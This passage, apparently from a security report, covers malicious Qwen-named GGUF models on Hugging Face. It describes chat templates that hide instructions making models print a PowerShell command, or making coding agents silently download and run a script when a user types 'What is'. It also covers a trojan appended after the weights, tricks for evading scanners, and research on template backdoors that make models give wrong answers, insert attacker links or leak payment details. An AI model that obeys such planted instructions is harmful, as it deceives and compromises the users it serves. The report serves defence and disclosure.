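Pluto compares the flaw to the one in PyTorch's restricted loader before version 2.6. The diffusers flaws that Infosecurity Magazine reported had a similar effect. Leaving trust_remote_code off is still worthwhile because it blocks the simple method behind qwen2-tiny, but the protection depends on the library having no other way to produce the same result.

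For this reason, Pluto recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no passwords or cloud keys and no outgoing network access. Without outgoing access, a miner could not send its work to the attacker and a reverse shell could not connect. The server outside the container needs protection too, because the qwen2-tiny campaign included a container-escape script.

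## Qwen copies in GGUF format with hidden malware

The qwen2-tiny attack needed custom model code, which the usual programs for running GGUF files do not use. In November 2026, attackers reached users of those programs through the chat template instead. Düzgün, a researcher with the security project Malspark, found five malicious GGUF models on the Hub, four of them with Qwen in their names. Two of the five also had a Windows program appended to the model file.

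### The layout of a GGUF file

The table lists the parts of a GGUF file in order, based on Düzgün's report and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

| Part | Contents | Does a loading program use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The letters GGUF, the format version, and the number of tensors and metadata entries | Yes |
| Metadata | Settings, tokenizer and chat template | Yes |
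| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, shape, number type and position | Yes |
| Padding | Filler that makes the weights start at a round position | No |
| Weights | The tensors | Yes |
| Anything after the last tensor | Normally nothing | No |

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio look up each tensor's position in the table, read those bytes and ignore everything else. Suppose the last tensor ends at byte 5.01 billion, but the file is 5.022 billion bytes long. The last 12 million bytes have no effect on the model, and the user gets no warning about them. A safetensors loader would reject a file with extra bytes at the end.

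A chat template can contain conditions and loops, and it can add text that never appears in the chat window. Programs written in C++ run templates in a restricted engine without Python, so a template normally cannot reach the operating system. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run an attacker's code, a flaw in versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. The templates in the five models that Düzgün found only added instructions to the conversation, which does not require such a flaw.

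### What Malspark scanned

Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), 226,310 of them had GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Malspark requested only the headers and ends of files, and analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review excluded security tests and research samples, leaving five malicious models, or about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. Guardian's count of 51,700 flagged models is much larger because it includes any file that could run code.

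| Repository | Downloads by November 27 |
|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 |
| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 |
| Three Qwen3 repositories from timdedid | 271, 136 and 75 |
| Total | 2,428 |

The four repositories with Qwen names account for 1,970 of these downloads, or 81%. The total had been 1,502 a day earlier, and the two Mir2k models account for most of the increase. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a total of 2,807 by November 28. Some of the later downloads probably came from researchers who had read Düzgün's report.

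Düzgün's headline refers to "2400+ victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody has published the number of infected computers, which could be far below 2,428 because both attacks needed something else to happen after the download.

The scan could have skipped some files and missed repositories where only one version of a model was malicious. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files in 180,000 repositories in April 2026, or about ten per repository, because uploaders often offer the same model at several levels of compression. Malspark analyzed an average of only 2.5 templates per repository. The difference could also have another explanation, since some GGUF files have no chat template and a model split across several files needs only one.

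Düzgün's laboratory tests also showed that an attacker can hide data among the compressed weights, which a scan of headers and file ends does not read. Such a scan would also miss harmful behavior learned in training. *Mind the Gap* describes models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave after conversion to GGUF. The attack worked on three language models and nine GGUF number types. In a test of insecure code, the full-precision and GGUF versions differed by 88.7 percentage points. An honest volunteer could therefore convert such a model and unknowingly publish a harmful copy.

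*Canary*, an undated audit on a personal website, reports a higher count of 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. The audit may use a broader definition than Malspark, which excluded tests and research samples. Some of the 24 may also have disappeared from the Hub before Malspark's scan.

### The Qwen3.5 copy with a trojan at the end

The most popular of the five, Mir2k's copy of Qwen3.5-9B, was a working model. "Abliterated" in its name means someone had removed the model's refusals. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that such versions often do not come from the original developer. Users therefore have to trust whoever modified the model, and may have no official file to compare it with.

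After the last tensor, the uploader added ollie, a remote access trojan that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. It takes up 11.47 megabytes, most of which is a bundled copy of Tor, software that conceals where internet traffic is going. About half a megabyte of filler follows it. If the uploader stored the model's nine billion numbers at four bits each, the weights would take up 4.5 gigabytes, and the trojan and filler would add less than 0.3%. Comparing the file's size with the model's size would therefore not reveal the trojan, though it would have exposed lqc_model.

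The altered template adds a hidden message, written in French, that tells the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. If the user runs the command, it extracts the trojan from the model file on the disk and starts it. Loading the model does not start the trojan. A cautious user might wonder why every answer begins with the same command, but someone who had asked for help with a technical problem could more easily mistake it for part of the answer.

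According to Düzgün's analysis, the trojan steals passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers and targets the cryptocurrency wallets Phantom and MetaMask. It can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and it mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle. KIberblick adds that the trojan cannot read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption. The trojan restarts every ten minutes and marks itself as a critical Windows process, so stopping it crashes the computer. These findings come from reading the program's code, and Düzgün does not report seeing it steal data from a real victim.

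The uploader created the Mir2k account on November 22 and made 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B and DeepSeek-V4. Local Model Watch says they were named after expected models, which the attacker may have planned to imitate on release. This does not fit every name, because DeepSeek had already released previews of V4. An empty repository contains nothing to scan, but a new account with a dozen of them named after other companies' models is suspicious.

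### What a scan would have found before November 26

Mir2k uploaded the two model files on November 22 and 24 with their original templates, then replaced both templates twice on November 26, about nine hours apart. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the first replacement worked only if the user had kept the model in a particular place, and the second searched more widely. The attacker was apparently still improving the method.

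| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Original | Tells the model to print a command |
| End of the file | Contains the trojan | Contains the trojan |
| Result of checking only the template | Nothing suspicious | A hidden instruction |
| Result of checking only for extra bytes | Extra data | The same extra data |

A scan on November 25 could have found the trojan but not the instruction to start it. A scanner that checked for extra bytes would have found a reason to block both models, while one that checked only templates would have passed them.

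The uploader had also made the trojan harder to detect. In the Qwen copy, a scanner reading only the last few kilobytes would not reach the trojan because of the filler. In the Inkling copy, the uploader compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that scanners use to identify Windows programs. A scanner can avoid both problems by comparing the file's length with the end of the last tensor, because it does not need to recognize the extra data.

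People who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 have the trojan on their disks without the template that triggers it. KIberblick advises organizations to record the hash of a checked file and use only that version. This would have protected them from the new template, but a hash only proves that a file is unchanged. An organization that missed the trojan when checking the first version would have kept distributing the infected file.

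### The Qwen3 models aimed at coding agents

The timdedid account uploaded its three models on November 21 and 22 and promoted them to people interested in security. All three repositories held the same file, a copy of Qwen3 1.7B. One was named qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored, which was misleading even apart from the malware.

These files had no program attached. Their template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is". When it found them, it added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download a script with PowerShell and run it in a hidden window. Coding agents often have permission to run commands so that they can install software or test their work. An agent that followed the instruction would run the script without the user having to copy anything.

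The attack could not work in an ordinary chat window, where the model cannot run commands. With an agent, it could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent's software allowed the command. A 1.7-billion-parameter model is small for this kind of work and might fail to use the tool correctly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have installed.

The common trigger phrase, "What is", made the attack easy to activate but also easier to notice than a rarer phrase would have. Anyone testing the model was likely to ask a question containing those words, and might then see it respond strangely.

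Ollama, a program for running models, also had a copy of the file in its public library. KIberblick found it still there on November 29, with 173 downloads. KIberblick compared hashes without downloading the model, and the copy exactly matched the malicious file in Düzgün's report. Removing the models from Hugging Face did not affect this copy.

### What the Hub's scanners showed

None of the published accounts gives the Hub's label for each of the five models. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the live files, and Faisal attributes this result to the researcher's own tests. The accounts therefore leave unclear whether the Hub showed "No issue" or no result, or what Guardian and JFrog's scanner reported.

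The scanners were unlikely to detect these attacks. Picklescan checks only pickle files, and VirusTotal probably had no record of the new uploads. The Palo Alto and JFrog scanners both cover GGUF files, but a template that only adds text contains no harmful code for them to find.

An antivirus program had the best chance of recognizing the trojan in the Qwen3.5 copy, since the uploader had not compressed it. But Hugging Face scans only files under two gigabytes for viruses, according to documentation cited by KIberblick, although the company says it scans every file. A nine-billion-parameter model would take up 2.25 gigabytes even at two bits per parameter, so the Hub's antivirus scan would have skipped the file if the limit applied. A compressed copy of Qwen3 1.7B could have been below the limit, but the timdedid file contained no program to detect.

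All five repositories were still online on November 27, when Düzgün published the report. According to Faisal, Hugging Face had disabled them by November 28 for breaking its content policy. KIberblick confirmed through the Hub's API on November 29 that they were unavailable. The timdedid models had been online for about a week, and the altered Mir2k templates for at most about two days.

Nearly all the technical details come from Düzgün. Local Model Watch marked the findings as unconfirmed on November 29 because Hugging Face had not publicly verified them. The removals make the report more credible, but they do not confirm every detail of how the trojan works.

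### Earlier tests of chat-template attacks

Researchers had demonstrated the template attack more than a year earlier. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a test by the AI security company Pillar Security on a GGUF copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The altered template made the model insert a malicious script when a user asked for a web page, but left other answers unchanged. Pillar also found that the Hub's web page displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a normal template in that file and a malicious one in another version of the model.

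Fogel and colleagues then tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, including five Qwen models but none from DeepSeek. They changed only the template, not the weights. The altered template produces the same prompt as the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. When it does, the template adds a hidden instruction before the normal prompt, in the part reserved for system instructions, which models learn to prioritize.

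*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes tests of each model with the normal and altered templates, both with and without the trigger. This separated the effect of the hidden instruction from any effect of the trigger phrase or the file change. Each of the two experiments used 500 prompts per condition, for a combined total of about 72,000 queries.

In the first experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. When only the phrase or only the altered template was present, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, the instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. The table lists the Qwen results.

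| Model | Correct answers, normal template | Correct answers, attack triggered | Included the visible link when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% | 100% |

The Qwen3 models followed the instruction to answer incorrectly less often than the Qwen2.5 models did, but both always added the link. Printing a fixed link is much like printing a fixed command, so Mir2k's Qwen3.5 copy would probably have followed its template reliably.

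Across all 18 models, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with a visible link, 81% with a link hidden in the page code and 67% with an encoded link. No model produced the link when the attack was not triggered. The researchers repeated the experiments on three models using llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs that run models. The results differed little because all four programs applied the altered template. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when the attack was triggered stayed between 3.8% and 9.8%.

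The attack was less reliable against agents running Qwen. The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether an attacker can redirect an agent's actions. The attack succeeded in 19.2% of AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.9% for Mistral-8B and 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, Qwen3-8B selected the attacker's tool in 15.8% of runs with the trigger and 7.0% of runs without it.

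Fogel and colleagues do not consider Qwen3's lower rate a safety feature. In about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks, the model's reasoning focused on the user's task and left out the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model ran out of reasoning space before it could act. The researchers think a more precisely written instruction would work better. In a separate demonstration with Qwen3-14B, a shopping agent sent test payment details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger, but these used a different task that never reached the checkout.

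These results make the timdedid attack plausible but do not give its success rate. The smallest Qwen model in the study had about three billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the timdedid model, and the agent tests used much larger models. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a related attack that puts a backdoor instruction after the system prompt, again without retraining the model.

### Whether an altered template is a vulnerability

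Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. Hugging Face replied a week later that the problem was a matter of how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability. It said it would not change the design immediately but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio received Pillar's report on June 20 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

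Both replies have some basis. A template is supposed to add text to a prompt, so a loading program that adds this text is working as intended. Publishers also customize templates for good reasons, such as letting a model use tools, so banning changes would break many legitimate copies. A malicious uploader could also still alter the weights.

LM Studio's answer is weaker in practice because its model search screen did not display chat templates at the time, so even careful users could not review them there. The Hub's page might also show the template from a different file. Pillar sells a product that detects malicious templates, so it benefits from treating them as a security problem, but its complaint about the display does not depend on that interest.

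Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered GGUF models to the Hub, then removed them. A screenshot of one, a backdoored Phi-4 model, shows a completed security scan with no warning. The researchers' proposed scanner would look for a template that checks the user's words for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. The timdedid template fits that description, but mir2k's template adds its instruction to every conversation, so a scanner that required a trigger phrase would miss it.

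Comparing a copy's template with the one in the official Qwen repository should reveal both changes. The comparison would also flag legitimate customizations, so someone would have to read the differences. Users can avoid the embedded template by telling llama.cpp or Ollama to use one they have checked. This blocks the hidden instructions but leaves any trojan in the file. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild the file without the extra bytes and keep the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises reading its code before using it, since Malspark published it only on November 27.
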